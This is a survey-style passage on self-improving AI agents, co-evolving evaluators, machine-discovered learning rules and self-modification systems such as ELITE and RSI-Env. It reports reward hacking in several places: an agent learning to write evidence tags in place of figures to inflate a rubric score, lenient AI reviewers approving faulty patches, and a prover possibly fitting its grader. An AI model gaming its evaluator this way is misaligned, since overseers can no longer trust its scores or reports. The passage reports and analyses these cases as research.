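The anchor contains no papers written by the agents themselves, and AI reviewers tend to be lenient with those. The researchers therefore added an adversarial pool, which holds the machine-written papers that the previous reviewer had accepted. The next reviewers are then chosen by this formula:

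½ × (share of good anchor papers accepted) + ¼ × (share of bad anchor papers rejected) + ¼ × (share of pool papers rejected)

A reviewer that rejects everything or accepts everything scores 0.5. One that correctly judges 80% of each kind of anchor paper and rejects 70% of the pool scores 0.775. The formula counts every paper in the pool as a mistake by the old reviewer, although nobody has checked whether some deserved acceptance.

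### What the guarantee covers

Everything that affects an agent's chance of passing a task stays the same within an epoch. Each epoch is an ordinary search against a fixed test, so the Huxley-Gödel Machine's theorem applies to it, under the same unrealistic assumptions. The guarantee would fail if the language model's provider updated the model during an epoch.

If the program compares evaluators on the whole anchor and uses no pool, each replacement is also guaranteed to raise the anchor score. If the scores are estimated, a replacement can lower the true anchor score by up to twice the estimation error. With errors of up to five points, the score could therefore fall by ten points without the program detecting it.

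Neither result shows that agents improve from one epoch to the next. Each reviewer applies different criteria, so a writer that wins under the fifth reviewer may be worse, by any outside standard, than the one that won under the third. Iacob and colleagues therefore compare the best writers from each epoch afterwards, using other judges.

The proof for evaluators also implies a limit on how many times they can be replaced, because each replacement must get at least one more anchor case right. An anchor of 100 equally weighted cases therefore allows at most 100 replacements. The evaluators, rather than the agents, are now tested on a fixed, finite benchmark. The adversarial pool can change the target further, but it removes the guarantee that the evaluators' overall score keeps rising.

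### Results in five domains

The main comparison is with the same kind of search using a fixed evaluator. All figures come from held-out tests:

| Domain | Held-out test | Fixed evaluator | Red Queen Gödel Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE (long software tasks) | 28 tasks | 75.0% | 82.1% |
| Polyglot | 166 exercises | 69.9% | 71.7% |
| Robot rewards (jumping) | 5 searches, 6 attempts each | 0.306 | 0.365 |
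| Paper writing, share accepted | 100 papers, 4 AI reviewers | 21.8% ± 4.0 | 40.5% ± 4.8 |
| Proof writing, marks out of 7 | 20 problems, 3 AI graders | 3.73 ± 0.43 | 4.33 ± 0.41 |

The margins for papers are 95% intervals, and those for proofs are standard errors, so doubling the latter gives a comparable range.

On DeepSWE, a score of 82.1% means 23 of 28 tasks solved, and 75.0% means 21. The 95% interval is about 64% to 92% for the higher score and 57% to 87% for the lower one, so the difference could easily be luck. Both searches used GPT-6 Astra at low reasoning effort, which solved 68.8% of these tasks in a plain scaffold.

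The evolving code reviewer probably contributed little to the lead. It was meant to add a second signal to the automatic tests, but every reviewer before the final one approved more than 80% of the patches that failed those tests. The final reviewer approved only 21% of the failing patches, but it also approved only 35% of the correct ones. The search had already produced the winning coder by the time this reviewer took over. A more likely benefit is that work on one role helps the other, since 83% of the accepted code changes affected parts that the coder and reviewer share.

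The gap on Polyglot is three exercises. The cost saving is clearer, because the search needed 26% to 42% fewer tokens (the units of text that language model companies charge for). Asking a reviewer about a patch takes one query, while a test requires the agent to attempt a whole task.

In the robot experiment, the tasks changed while the evaluator stayed the same. The search first rewarded agents for making a simulated robot walk on open ground, then added obstacles of increasing width. All five searches with obstacles produced a robot that jumped in the final test, compared with three of five without them. With only five searches per version, this difference could be due to chance.

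Paper writing shows the largest gain, and the panel of judges includes the system's own reviewer. Without that reviewer, the average acceptance rate is 43.7% for the new writer and 25.7% for the old one, so the lead doesn't depend on it. But the remaining judges disagree widely. The Sakana reviewer, a prompt from an earlier project, accepted 5% of the new writer's papers, while the reviewer from the fixed-evaluator search accepted 86%. All the judges ran on GPT-5.5, the same model as the writers, so they may miss the same flaws. No human expert read the papers. The experiment therefore shows that the new writer is better at getting papers accepted by several GPT-5.5 reviewers, but not whether its papers are better.

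The proof-writing results depend more on the system's own grader. Without that grader's scores, the new prover averages 4.03, ahead of the fixed-evaluator prover's 3.60 but about the same as the 4.08 of a hand-built prover that did not benefit from the search. The system's own grader gave full marks to 12 of the new prover's 20 proofs, while the two other graders gave full marks to eight and nine. The system's grader may be more accurate, or the prover may have learned what it rewards.

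The evidence that the evaluators improved is better, because people had already graded the test cases. In a separate experiment with 548 graded proofs, the evolved grader matched the human grade exactly in 67.3% of cases, compared with 56.0% when the program never replaced evaluators. The intervals, 57.6% to 76.9% and 44.7% to 67.2%, overlap. When the grader's code could evolve but the evaluator used in the search stayed fixed, agreement was 65.7%, almost as high as with the full system.

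The adversarial pool worked as designed. The reviewer from the fixed-evaluator search accepted AI-written papers up to 1.91 times as often as human ones, while the reviewer selected with the pool accepted both at about the same rate, roughly 30%. Accuracy on human papers fell from 84% to 80%. Equal acceptance rates are a sensible aim only if the AI-written papers are about as good as the human ones, which nobody measured.

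### Learning an evaluator from ten examples

The paper reviewers had hundreds of human decisions to learn from. In *Who Grades the Grader?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ask how far a system can get with ten labelled examples. Their system, Double Ratchet, has two loops. One writes short pieces of guidance, called skills, for an agent with a frozen model, and the other builds the metric that grades the agent's practice attempts.

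The metric combines small detectors that each look for one defect, such as a crash or a database query that doesn't group its results. An output passes if the combination finds no defect. When the metric misses many failures of one kind, a language model writes a new detector for them. The program then ranks combinations by how often they agree with the ten labels, multiplied by a measure of how often they agree with the majority of detectors on unlabelled outputs, minus a small penalty for length. It rejects any combination that passes or fails every output. Progress is measured on a separate locked test set, which neither loop reads.

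The system is meant for tasks without a good metric, so the researchers tested how much of the gain from the best available metric a learned one could recover. They ran the skill loop three times with each metric. The learned metric recovered 106% of the gain on short Python exercises, 110% on database queries and 88% on writing analyst reports. The held-out sets had only 40 to 48 items, so the figures above 100% just mean that the two versions did about equally well.

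These results are weaker evidence for the learned metric than they seem. On the database queries, it agreed with the true result only 50% of the time. When the researchers removed the safeguards that tie the metric to the ten labels, it collapsed in all three report-writing runs and passed 94% to 100% of attempts, yet the agent's final score was as good as with the safeguards. Practice alone apparently produced much of the improvement, partly because the agent can learn from the error messages that failed attempts leave. A company using the collapsed metric to decide which reports to send to customers would have sent nearly all of them.

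Report writing also produced a case of gaming. One part of the scoring rubric counted evidence tags, which link figures to their sources. The evolved skills led the agent to write the tag in place of the number, and the rubric score went up. A stronger language model, kept outside both loops, preferred the reports from before the search in 88% of the pairs it could decide. Adding one detector for tags without a number nearby cut such tags from about 30% to 1%.

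The outside judge still preferred the old reports almost as often, because it treated the required tag format as a defect. After the researchers explained the format, it chose the repaired reports in 77% of decided pairs, compared with 51.5% for the unrepaired reports under the same explanation, so the detector had improved the reports as well as the score. Both corrections required someone to examine why an evaluator had reached its verdicts.

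### What happens without an anchor

*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* and *Who Grades the Grader?* agree that evaluators need an anchor, and other evidence supports this. Iacob and colleagues cite research showing that a language model's preference for its own writing grows with its ability to recognise that writing. *The Blind Curator* (2026) describes how such bias can build up in an agent that collects skills. AI judges often report certain failures, such as a confident misquotation, as successes, so the agent no longer sees the evidence that would make it discard a bad skill. Training on self-made programming puzzles fails similarly when no interpreter screens the puzzles.

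The need for an anchor weakens the claim that a moving evaluator escapes human goals, but the method is still useful because judging existing work is often much easier than specifying good work in advance. For example, no test suite exists for a new research paper, but conferences have already accepted and rejected thousands of papers. An evaluator trained on those decisions can grade new papers, which makes possible a search that otherwise couldn't begin.

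But the search soon produces work unlike anything in the anchor. The DeepSWE reviewers kept being promoted for their results on the labelled cases while approving almost every faulty patch that the search produced. As the agents get stronger, this mismatch should grow unless people keep labelling new cases. Zhang, Wang and colleagues write that "the anchor cannot be manufactured." In *who evaluates the evaluator*, a plainer account of their system, Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) concede that the anchor "pins the evaluation to whatever that ground truth can already measure". They would like to use it only as a guardrail, with richer objectives on top, and regard the adversarial pool as a first small example.

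Updating the evaluator more often would not remove the problem. *DUET* (2026) updates an agent and its grader together in every round, so scores from different rounds come from different graders, and a rising score could mean either a better agent or a more lenient grader.

### Opponents instead of evaluators

Competition can provide a changing challenge without human labels, as in Go. *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Core War, a 1984 game in which small programs called warriors share the memory of a simulated computer. Each warrior tries to be the last one running by crashing the others, for example by overwriting their code. The rules allow any computation, which leaves far more room for new strategies than most games do.

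The search starts with one warrior. In each round, the language model GPT-4.1 mini repeatedly rewrites warriors to find one that survives best against all the previous winners. That warrior then joins the opponents for the next round. Within a round, the search uses MAP-Elites, which compares warriors only with others that use similar amounts of memory and run similar numbers of parallel processes.

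To study the effect of a fixed opponent, the researchers ran a separate one-round search against each of 294 human-written warriors. Collectively, the evolved warriors beat or tied 96.3% of these opponents, but a typical one beat or tied only 27.9%. Each had mostly learned to beat its own opponent, much like an agent overfitted to a benchmark.

In the full version, the researchers ran 96 searches and tested the winners of successive rounds against 317 human-written warriors that had played no part in choosing them. Winners from later rounds could beat or draw with a larger share of these warriors. They became more general as the challenge kept changing, which is what critics of fixed benchmarks would hope for.

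The searches also became more alike. Warriors from different starting points increasingly won and lost against the same opponents, even though their code remained as varied as before. Kumar and colleagues compare this to the separate evolution of eyes in insects and mammals. The convergence is less welcome for open-endedness, because a process that keeps arriving at one general strategy will eventually stop producing surprises. It was slow, and it comes partly from the design, since each new opponent changes the challenge less as the list of past opponents grows.

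Shortening the list of opponents causes a different problem. Suppose warrior A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. A search that only has to beat the latest winner can go from C to B to A and back to C forever. Each new warrior beats the last one, but the warriors don't improve. Kumar and colleagues found 77% fewer such triples when each warrior had to face up to ten previous winners instead of only one.

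Evaluators could cycle too. Each time the Red Queen Gödel Machine replaces a reviewer, it rebuilds its adversarial pool from the papers the old reviewer had accepted. One reviewer might learn to reject papers that overstate their results, and its successor might learn to catch missing experiments but let overstatement through again. The anchor supplies three-quarters of the score, which should limit cycling, but only for faults that appear in the labelled papers. Keeping examples from every earlier epoch in the pool would guard against cycling on other faults, but would require more grading.

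## Learned objectives and machine-discovered learning rules

The Red Queen Gödel Machine replaces its evaluators, but people wrote the formula that selects the winning evaluator. Other systems learn the objective itself, or the rule by which a learner improves. Such a system has an inner objective, which a learner optimises while it learns, and an outer objective, which the system uses to select that learner or its learning rule.

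Suppose simulated animals live on an island with berries and hawks. Each animal learns by trial and error to collect as much as it can of an inborn reward, and the rewards differ between families. After many lifetimes, a program keeps the reward whose owners lived longest. The numbers are invented:

| Inborn reward | What the animals learn to do | Average reward collected | Average days survived |
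|---|---|---|---|
| +1 per berry | Forage in the open all day | 60 | 20 |
| +1 per berry, −1 per hour in the open | Eat quickly and return to cover | 35 | 55 |
| −1 per hour in the open | Hide until they starve | 0 | 8 |

The program selects reward functions by days survived, the outer objective, and ignores collected reward, the inner objective. It therefore keeps the second function, although animals with the first collected more reward. The animals never learn how many days they have left.

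Hoppmann and Scholz write the two levels as nested problems. The inner one adjusts a learner's weights θ to one task. The outer one adjusts φ, whatever all the learners share, to minimise their average loss after learning. On the island, φ is the inborn reward. Researchers also have to test such a system at two levels, holding back whole tasks as well as some of the data within each task.

### Where rewards come from

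The classical statement of this idea is by Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?* They start with an agent, a collection of environments, and a fitness function F that turns the history h of an agent's life into a number. The optimal reward r* is the one that leads to the highest average fitness:

r* = the reward r that maximises the average of F(h) over the environments, where h is the life of an agent that learns from r

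This definition doesn't require r* to resemble F. In one experiment, the agent lives on a grid of 36 squares, with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness rises by one for every step on which it isn't hungry, and water adds nothing. But a thirsty agent can't eat, and thirst soon returns after each drink. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions, each assigning a value to each of the four combinations of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

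Many of them led to more eating than the best reward based on hunger alone. The best one gave −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty and −0.01 for being only hungry, so it included a small penalty for thirst. When the penalty was too large, the agents drank so much that they seldom ate.

Given unlimited time, the learning method would in theory find the best behaviour from the hunger reward too. The thirst penalty probably helps because a life lasts only 75,000 steps, and with the penalty, the agent learns to drink long before it could work out that drinking leads to food. The reward therefore encodes that water matters, which is true in every environment, but each agent still has to learn where its own water is.

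A second experiment produced something like curiosity. Food sat in closed boxes and escaped one step after the agent opened them. In one version, there was no food for the first 10,000 steps, which was half of the agents' lives. The best of about 54,000 reward functions penalized a half-open box slightly less than a closed one, so the agents spent that time opening empty boxes. When food appeared, they could eat at once, while agents with a hunger reward only then began to learn how to get food from the boxes.

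The fitness function selected these agents' goal because it would be useful later, though an observer who saw only the first half would think the agents had chosen a pointless goal themselves. People wrote that function, chose the environments, and decided that rewards could depend on hunger and the state of the boxes.

### A learning rule made of weights

People usually also write the update rule, which turns a learner's experience into changes to its weights. Most rules in reinforcement learning rely on a value function, a prediction of how much reward will follow from a situation. An action that turns out better than predicted becomes more likely. In *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Oh, Hessel and colleagues (2020) had a program discover both what an agent should predict and how it should use the predictions.

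Their rule, the Learned Policy Gradient, is a neural network with its own weights η. The agent is a separate learner with weights θ. In each situation it produces probabilities for its actions and a list of 30 numbers, y, to which nobody has given a meaning. An update has three steps:

1. The agent acts for 20 steps.
2. The rule reads the record from the last step back to the first. For each step it receives the reward, whether the episode ended, how much later rewards count, the probability of the chosen action, and y before and after the action.
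3. The rule outputs two targets. One, π̂, sets how strongly to raise or lower the probability of the chosen action. The other, ŷ, is the list of numbers that y should move towards.

The rule's inputs don't include the agent's surroundings or which action it took, so it can train agents for a maze or an arcade game without modification.

The outer objective is the total reward an agent earns at the end of its training, averaged over environments and starting weights. Improving the rule requires the meta-gradient, which measures how each weight in η affects that reward.

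Suppose the rule has a single weight η and changes an agent's single weight from θ to θ + 2η. If the agent starts at 1 and η is 0.5, it ends at 2. In environment A, an agent with weight θ earns 10 − (θ − 4)², so this agent earns 6. With η = 0.6, it would have ended at 2.2 and earned 6.76. In environment B, an agent with weight θ earns 10 − (θ − 1.5)², so the same increase in η would lower the reward from 9.75 to 9.51. The program raises η because the gain of 0.76 in A is larger than the loss of 0.24 in B.

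In practice the program computes all the slopes at once by working backwards through the agent's updates, rather than trying out new values. Tracing a whole lifetime would take too much memory, so the researchers cut the calculation off after a limited number of updates. They also added penalties that stabilise the rule and a procedure that picks learning rates for each environment, because the search was unstable without them.

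The search used only 15 small training environments. Most were grids with objects to collect, and the rest were chains of choices in which the first action determines a reward given at the end. The discovered rule beat A2C, a standard rule designed by people, in most of these environments. The search also determined what y represents. A simple model could recover the true value function from y's 30 numbers almost as well as from a conventional method's output, and could also recover values for shorter time horizons. A version of the rule that had to use an ordinary value function did much worse.

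The rule was then used to train agents on Atari games, none of which had been used to discover it. The agents exceeded human scores on 14 games, but the rule still performed worse than A2C overall. Two years later, *Discovered Policy Optimisation* argued that attempts to discover such rules with little built-in structure had not yet succeeded.

### The rule discovered in 2025

That judgement is now out of date. *disco rl*, the project page for a *Nature* article by Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025), presents a machine-discovered learning rule called DiscoRL that matches or beats the best existing rules on several demanding benchmarks.

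The design follows the 2020 one on a larger scale. A neural network called the meta-network takes in an agent's predictions and rewards and defines the agent's loss, the quantity the agent reduces as it learns. The loss covers the agent's choice of actions and its predictions, some of which again have no assigned meaning. The meta-network begins with random weights, so the first agents learn by a random rule.

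Hundreds of agents then train in parallel, each in its own environment but all using the same meta-network. The program estimates how well they perform and computes a meta-gradient, which shows how to change the meta-network so that agents trained with it would do better. Computing the meta-gradient takes a lot of memory and computation, and much of the project's engineering went into reducing both.

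The researchers ran the discovery process on two sets of environments:

| Rule | Environments used for discovery | Environments used only for testing |
|---|---|---|
| Disco57 | 57 Atari games | ProcGen (games with computer-generated levels), DMLab-30 (tasks in 3D worlds), Crafter, NetHack, Sokoban |
| Disco103 | The Atari games, ProcGen and DMLab-30 | Crafter, NetHack, Sokoban |

Disco57's Atari score is like a self-rewriting agent's score on the tasks that guided its search. The other environments, which differ from Atari in what agents see and which actions they can take, are a better test, and the rule worked there without adjustment. It also worked for agents with many more weights and much more training data than those used to discover it.

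The discovered predictions differed from a value function. They captured events in the fairly near future that no one had specified in advance, such as a large reward or a moment when the agent would give several actions similar probabilities.

Oh, Kemaev and colleagues also report that the rule improves with the number, variety and difficulty of the environments and with total experience. The step from 57 to 103 environments increased number, variety and difficulty together, so it can't show which matters most. The 2020 experiments suggest that the kind of environment matters, since adding the chains with delayed rewards significantly improved the Atari results.

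The researchers used ProcGen and DMLab-30 to evaluate Disco57, then made them part of the objective for Disco103 when they wanted a stronger rule, much as other researchers replace a benchmark that agents have outgrown.

### Language models that rewrite training algorithms

A meta-gradient adjusts the weights of a learning rule, while a language-model agent can read and rewrite the code of a training algorithm. An improved algorithm would matter more than a better scaffold in one respect, because it would benefit every model trained with it, including the one inside the next agent.

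*AI4AI-Bench* (Chi, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how well current agents do this on ten research projects. Eight involve different kinds of training algorithm, and two involve methods for combining or shrinking finished models. An agent had four hours on one graphics processor to improve the algorithm, and could change the loss, the optimiser and the data. During that time it could run a test that needed little compute any number of times. The researchers then ran its code from scratch for up to 12 hours and measured the resulting model with an evaluator that the agent could not access.

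Since the projects use different measures, the researchers put them all on one scale. A useless model scores 0, the project's original algorithm 0.1, and a perfect result 1. In one project, the original algorithm produced a model that followed the test's instructions 42.4% of the time, and an agent raised this to 62.2%. The agent's score is 0.1 + 0.9 × (0.622 − 0.424) / (1 − 0.424), or about 0.41.

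Across 290 attempts by six language models at various levels of reasoning effort, the average score was 0.166. The best model, Claude Opus 5, averaged 0.250. In 124 attempts (43%), the result was worse than the original algorithm's. A perfect score is out of reach in most of these projects, so the low averages are a poor measure of how much improvement was possible, but that limit does less to explain those 124 results.

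A language model also sorted the submissions by what they changed:

| Change | Submissions | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Only how the run goes, such as its length or learning rate | 141 | 0.126 |
| How the model learns, such as its loss, update rule or data | 122 | 0.226 |

Chi and colleagues warn that stronger models make the deeper changes more often, so the models may account for part of the gap. More reasoning effort raised the share of deeper changes from 8% to 64% and the average score from 0.094 to 0.196.

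The most successful change was in a project that trained a model to solve Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. The original algorithm rewarded the model for solving puzzles, and the model solved 17% of them. Some agents generated large numbers of puzzles, labelled each position with the best move, and trained the model to copy those moves. It then solved all the test puzzles. These agents changed the inner objective from earning rewards to imitating an expert, while the outer objective remained the share of puzzles solved. This method requires computing the best move, so it would not work in most of the environments where DiscoRL does.

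Without the Sokoban project, the deeper changes still averaged 0.182 against 0.128. Chi and colleagues conclude that today's agents mostly recover a competent standard algorithm rather than design a better one. Their scale gives partial credit for near misses, partly so that others could train agents on the benchmark, which would turn it into an objective.

### Trying to remove the outer level

DiscoRL learns its update rule, but people wrote the procedure that improves the meta-network. A second learned rule could improve the first, but that rule would also need something to improve it. Kirsch and Schmidhuber (2022), in *Eliminating Meta Optimization Through Self-Referential Meta Learning*, try to end this regress with a neural network that changes all its own weights, including those that determine how it changes itself.

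A network has far more weights than outputs, so it produces two short lists of numbers and multiplies every number in one by every number in the other to get the weight changes. Lists of 100 and 50 numbers would give 5,000 changes. A network with fixed weights and a large enough memory could imitate this, but somebody would have to set the fixed weights first, which Kirsch and Schmidhuber want to avoid.

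Their method starts with a random network. It repeatedly picks a network from a pool, favouring those with a higher average reward, lets it act and modify itself for a while, and adds the modified version to the pool. The modifications don't follow a prescribed formula, so a network can become better at changing itself as well as at the task.

In the first of three small tests, the network chose between two levers, one that always gave a reward and one that never did. After about 40 rounds it always chose the right lever, which was no faster than hill climbing, a method that makes random changes and keeps the best. In the second test, the levers swapped at random times, and the network learned to switch, provided it received the reward as an input. In the third, balancing a pole on a moving cart, it improved faster than hill climbing and reached about 100 steps. This advantage suggests that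 the selection also favoured networks that modify themselves well.

Kirsch and Schmidhuber leave open whether their loop is still a minimal outer optimiser. The loop has no human-designed update rule at the outer level, but it keeps an objective there, since reward determines which networks run more often. The archive of the Darwin Gödel Machine works in much the same way, with a language model proposing the changes. Without an objective, Kirsch and Schmidhuber's loop would have no basis for selecting one self-modification over another.

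### Can enough environments make the outer objective unimportant?

In these systems a machine writes some or all of the inner objective, but people still write the outer one. A defender can reply that this hardly matters if the outer objective is general enough. DiscoRL's outer objective is to learn well in 103 very different environments. No single game dominates it, and anyone who uses the finished rule supplies their own reward. Choosing such an objective commits people to much less than choosing a coding benchmark, and DiscoRL's results in unfamiliar games support this.

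But an average over many environments still depends on which environments are included. Suppose rule P scores 0.8 in games that give frequent rewards and 0.2 in games that give rare ones, while rule Q scores 0.6 in both. With 103 environments, P has the higher average if at least 69 of them give frequent rewards, and otherwise Q does. Neither rule is better in general, so the people who chose the environments also determined which rule ranks higher, perhaps without noticing.

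The collection also has limits that adding more environments of the same kind wouldn't remove. Every environment in it is a simulation that returns a numerical reward, so the search never favours a rule for handling problems with no agreed score, such as judging a scientific paper. A related risk, noted by Oh, Hessel and colleagues, is that a discovered rule may pick up unintended biases from its training environments.

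A program could supply more environments than people can collect. *Discovering General Reinforcement Learning Algorithms with Adversarial Environment Design* (2023) combines Learned Policy Gradient with the kind of environment design PAIRED introduced for mazes. People then don't have to list the environments one by one, though they still define the space of environments the program can choose from.

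Designers cannot avoid choosing environments by including all of them. According to the no-free-lunch theorems of optimisation, all search methods do equally well when averaged over every possible problem with equal weight. An outer objective that broad would therefore give no basis for selecting one learning rule over another. A discovered rule can be good only because its environments share some structure, such as causes that precede their effects and situations that resemble earlier ones. Broadening the set of environments helps if the problems people care about also have that structure, as whoever picks the environments must assume.

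Another option is to have no outer score. In *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action* (2024), simulated agents inherit a slightly changed copy of their parent's reward function, learn from it during their lives, and die of hunger or old age. Unlike in the experiments of Singh and colleagues, no program ranks them, and a reward function spreads if its owners have more offspring. But the designers decide how much food there is and how quickly an agent starves, and changing either can change which rewards survive.

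## Self-improvement without benchmark scores in the loop

In several systems from the second half of 2026, agents rewrite themselves without benchmark scores guiding the search. The designers use benchmarks only to measure the agents, so they need another way to choose which changes to keep.

### Merging edits instead of ranking agents

In the system that Ren and colleagues built, a language model decides by reading code. They call it ELITE, short for "Explore-then-Integrate". In each generation it tries several edits to the same agent and merges the most promising ideas into one descendant. One generation, which improved the agent's tool for running shell commands, illustrates the five steps:

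1. *Proposals.* The model reads the agent's source code and a short history of earlier changes, then writes seven proposals. Each names one limitation, a way to fix it, and the conditions for calling the fix complete. One proposal was to report a command's exit code, the number that shows whether it failed. Another was to read output continuously, because long output made the tool time out.
2. *Separate edits.* The agent carries out each proposal on a fresh copy of the same parent, which produces seven children.
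3. *First check.* Scripts discard any child whose code doesn't compile or load, or that changed files it was not allowed to touch.
4. *Merging.* The model reads a summary of every remaining child, picks one to three, and studies their code in full. It looks for mechanisms that complement, duplicate or contradict each other, and for any that are incomplete or needlessly complicated. It then rewrites the chosen ones as a single change to the original parent. The merged tool returned all 100,000 lines of a test command's output along with the correct exit code, which neither child could do alone.
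5. *Second check.* Scripts run the merged agent through a few prepared scenarios to see whether it handles tool calls in the right order and stops within set limits. If it fails, the parent stays.

Merging can also correct a child's mistakes. One child had loosened the matching in text replacement, so a request to replace "timeout_s", which was not in the file, changed "timeout_ms" instead. The merged version allows only differences in trailing spaces.

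Ren and colleagues compared ELITE with their own runs of the Darwin and Huxley-Gödel Machines, starting from the same agent. Those two systems used scores on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a newer collection of large software tasks, to guide their searches. The table gives averages over three runs with DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the frozen model, except that the last row comes from a single run:

| System | SWE-bench Pro (60 tasks) | SWE-bench Verified (50) | Polyglot (50) | Search time | Search cost |
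|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 60.0% | 64.0% | 64.0% | – | – |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 86.7% | 63.3% | 62.7% | 43.2 hours | $45 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 88.3% | 65.3% | 64.7% | 15.7 hours | $30 |
| ELITE | 85.6% | 73.3% | 69.3% | 4.9 hours | $8 |
| ELITE without the two checks | 59.4% | 51.3% | 45.3% | – | – |
| ELITE, but keeping the top-scoring child | 91.7% | 70.0% | 62.0% | – | – |

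On SWE-bench Pro, ELITE finished less than one task behind the Darwin Gödel Machine and less than two behind the Huxley-Gödel Machine, although only the other two optimized for those tasks. On SWE-bench Verified and Polyglot, every ELITE run beat every run of either of the other systems. Its average lead over the Huxley-Gödel Machine was four tasks on Verified and about two on Polyglot. The version in the last row, whose search kept whichever child scored best on 30 of the Pro tasks, fits the same pattern, as it did better on Pro but worse elsewhere.

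The savings come mostly from skipping about 800 task attempts per search. The difference in hours also depends on the settings, since the Darwin Gödel Machine made one edit at a time and ELITE made as many as seven.

Much of ELITE's gain on Pro came early. When Ren and colleagues later scored the seven children from the first successful generation of one run, six scored between 76.7% and 83.3%, each with a different edit. The merged agent scored 81.7%, and the rest of the search added only three tasks. The starting agent was evidently easy to improve. In a single run starting from a more established agent, mini-swe-agent with Claude Opus 5.5, ELITE gained seven tasks on Pro, four on SWE-bench Verified and three on Polyglot.

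Without the two checks, the agent ended up no better than the starting agent on Pro and much worse on the other benchmarks. ELITE follows a single line of descent, so a broken agent becomes the ancestor of every later one, and the search has no scores to show when it should return to an earlier agent. In the run the researchers examined most closely, the first check rejected seven of 48 edits, six of them by mistake. The second rejected two of seven merged agents for real faults, so it probably provides most of the protection. Neither check measures ability, and two of the five updates that passed in this run lowered the Pro score.

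### Learning from the work of editing

An agent can also learn from its own attempts at self-modification. *SelfSearch* (Yang, Kong and Jo, 2026) gives each new agent the records of earlier editing sessions, including the reasoning, tool calls and errors. One agent had trouble reading a long record, so it built a text-search tool, which it later used to check a repair in the Sphinx software project.

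The search runs two lines of agents for ten generations without testing them on a benchmark along the way. The average score of the two final agents beat the starting agent's in all six combinations of model and benchmark, by about 1 to 7.3 points. The best single agent's score rose from 43.8% to 55.1% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 tasks in a command-line environment.

Yang and colleagues also compared their method with searches guided by scores on ten tasks. With DeepSeek models, each of their two agents solved 96 of 110 other SWE-bench tasks, and the better score-guided search solved 95. That search cost $7.90, and their method cost $4.03.

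### Adapting to tasks with no answer key

Office and legal work seldom comes with a test of whether the result is right. *Harness²* (Xu, Chen et al., 2026) describes a system that adapts the scaffold to each such task as it arrives. The agent first attempts the task with its usual scaffold. An editor model reads the record and proposes two edits, one for a general weakness such as poor planning and one for the task's subject. The agent repeats the task with each edit. The editor then compares the three attempts, combines the changes that seem to have helped, and has the agent do the task once more. The system saves the lessons in a library for later tasks.

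Edited scaffolds beat the usual one by 1.2 to 4.5 points on JobBench, a set of professional tasks, and by up to 11.8 points on a legal benchmark. Claude Opus 4.8 both edited the scaffolds and graded JobBench. It edited without seeing the grading criteria, but the same preferences may have influenced its edits and its grades. Five models that each edited their own scaffold also improved on every benchmark, so the gains do not depend entirely on a strong editor.

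The repeated attempts are essential. When the editor changed the scaffold without them and without the library, the score on coding tasks fell from 73.4 to 63.2. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), the critical study that *Dalek* cites, found a similar problem with a method that revises one scaffold for many tasks. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, with no tests to learn from, the revised scaffolds averaged 67.4% and the original 68.2%. Making five attempts with the original and letting the model pick one gave 72.3%.

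Harness² makes at least four attempts at each task, so part of its gain could also come from extra computation. On the two benchmarks where Xu, Chen and colleagues counted all computation, no rival method both used less computation and performed better.

Later results are mixed. In *Verify by Doing* (2026), an agent and its evaluator revise their scaffolds together during a single task, and the system beat the other methods that had no outside feedback. But *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (2026) reports that withholding the grader usually reduces gains or makes them inconsistent. On one benchmark, late-round successes fell from 15 to 5 out of 36.

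### Leaving the direction open

All of these systems are told what kind of work to get better at. *RSI-Env* (Qu, Fan et al., 2026) also tries letting the agent choose. The agent can retrain its model as well as rewrite its scaffold. It starts with a minimal scaffold and Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small open model, and has up to ten rounds of three hours each. A controller outside its reach accepts any new version that loads and runs, whatever its ability, and that version carries out the next round.

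The instructions come in three kinds. The open goal is to improve the agent's capabilities in a direction of its own choice without losing existing ones. A directed goal names a broad area, which is reasoning, knowledge or the use of tools. In the third setting, the agent is given a named benchmark and can ask for its scores on it. The researchers tested the results on GPQA Diamond (198 science questions), AIME 2026 (30 competition problems in mathematics), Terminal-Bench 2.1 and 500 short factual questions from SimpleQA:

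| Goal | GPQA | AIME | Terminal-Bench | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 65.2% | 53.3% | 12.4% | 82.0% |
| Open | 73.2% | 56.7% | 9.0% | 77.2% |
| Reasoning | 69.2% | 53.3% | 6.7% | 80.0% |
| Use of tools | 70.2% | 70.0% | 14.6% | 80.0% |
| Knowledge | 53.0% | 66.7% | 5.6% | 88.0% |
| Named benchmark (a separate run for each) | – | 60.0% | 18.0% | 65.6% |

With the open goal, the agent answered 16 more GPQA questions correctly and 24 fewer SimpleQA questions. Its AIME score rose by 3.3 points, which is one problem out of 30. The average of the four scores rose by less than one point.

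The scores may also be noisier than they look. Qu and colleagues describe the GPQA, AIME and SimpleQA scores as averages over three attempts. But every AIME score matches a whole number of correct answers out of 30, and every GPQA score a whole number out of 198, which would be unlikely if they were averages. These scores may therefore come from a single attempt per question.

The goals also predict the gains poorly. The agent told to improve its reasoning gained nothing on AIME, while the one told to improve its tool use solved five more problems. The tool-use agent solved two more of the 89 tasks on Terminal-Bench, even though a task counted as solved if any of three attempts succeeded. An agent with SimpleQA as its named target and access to scores fell 16 points on that benchmark.

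The knowledge run is the best example of repeated self-improvement. A change to the scaffold raised SimpleQA from 82.0% to 85.0%. The improved agent then wrote 48 training examples and retrained its model on them, which raised the score to 88.0%. So few examples can't have taught it many facts, so they probably changed how it answers. Over the same run, it lost 24 of the 198 GPQA questions. The open run is weaker evidence of repeated improvement, because the controller accepted only one new version in 29 hours, a change to the scaffold.

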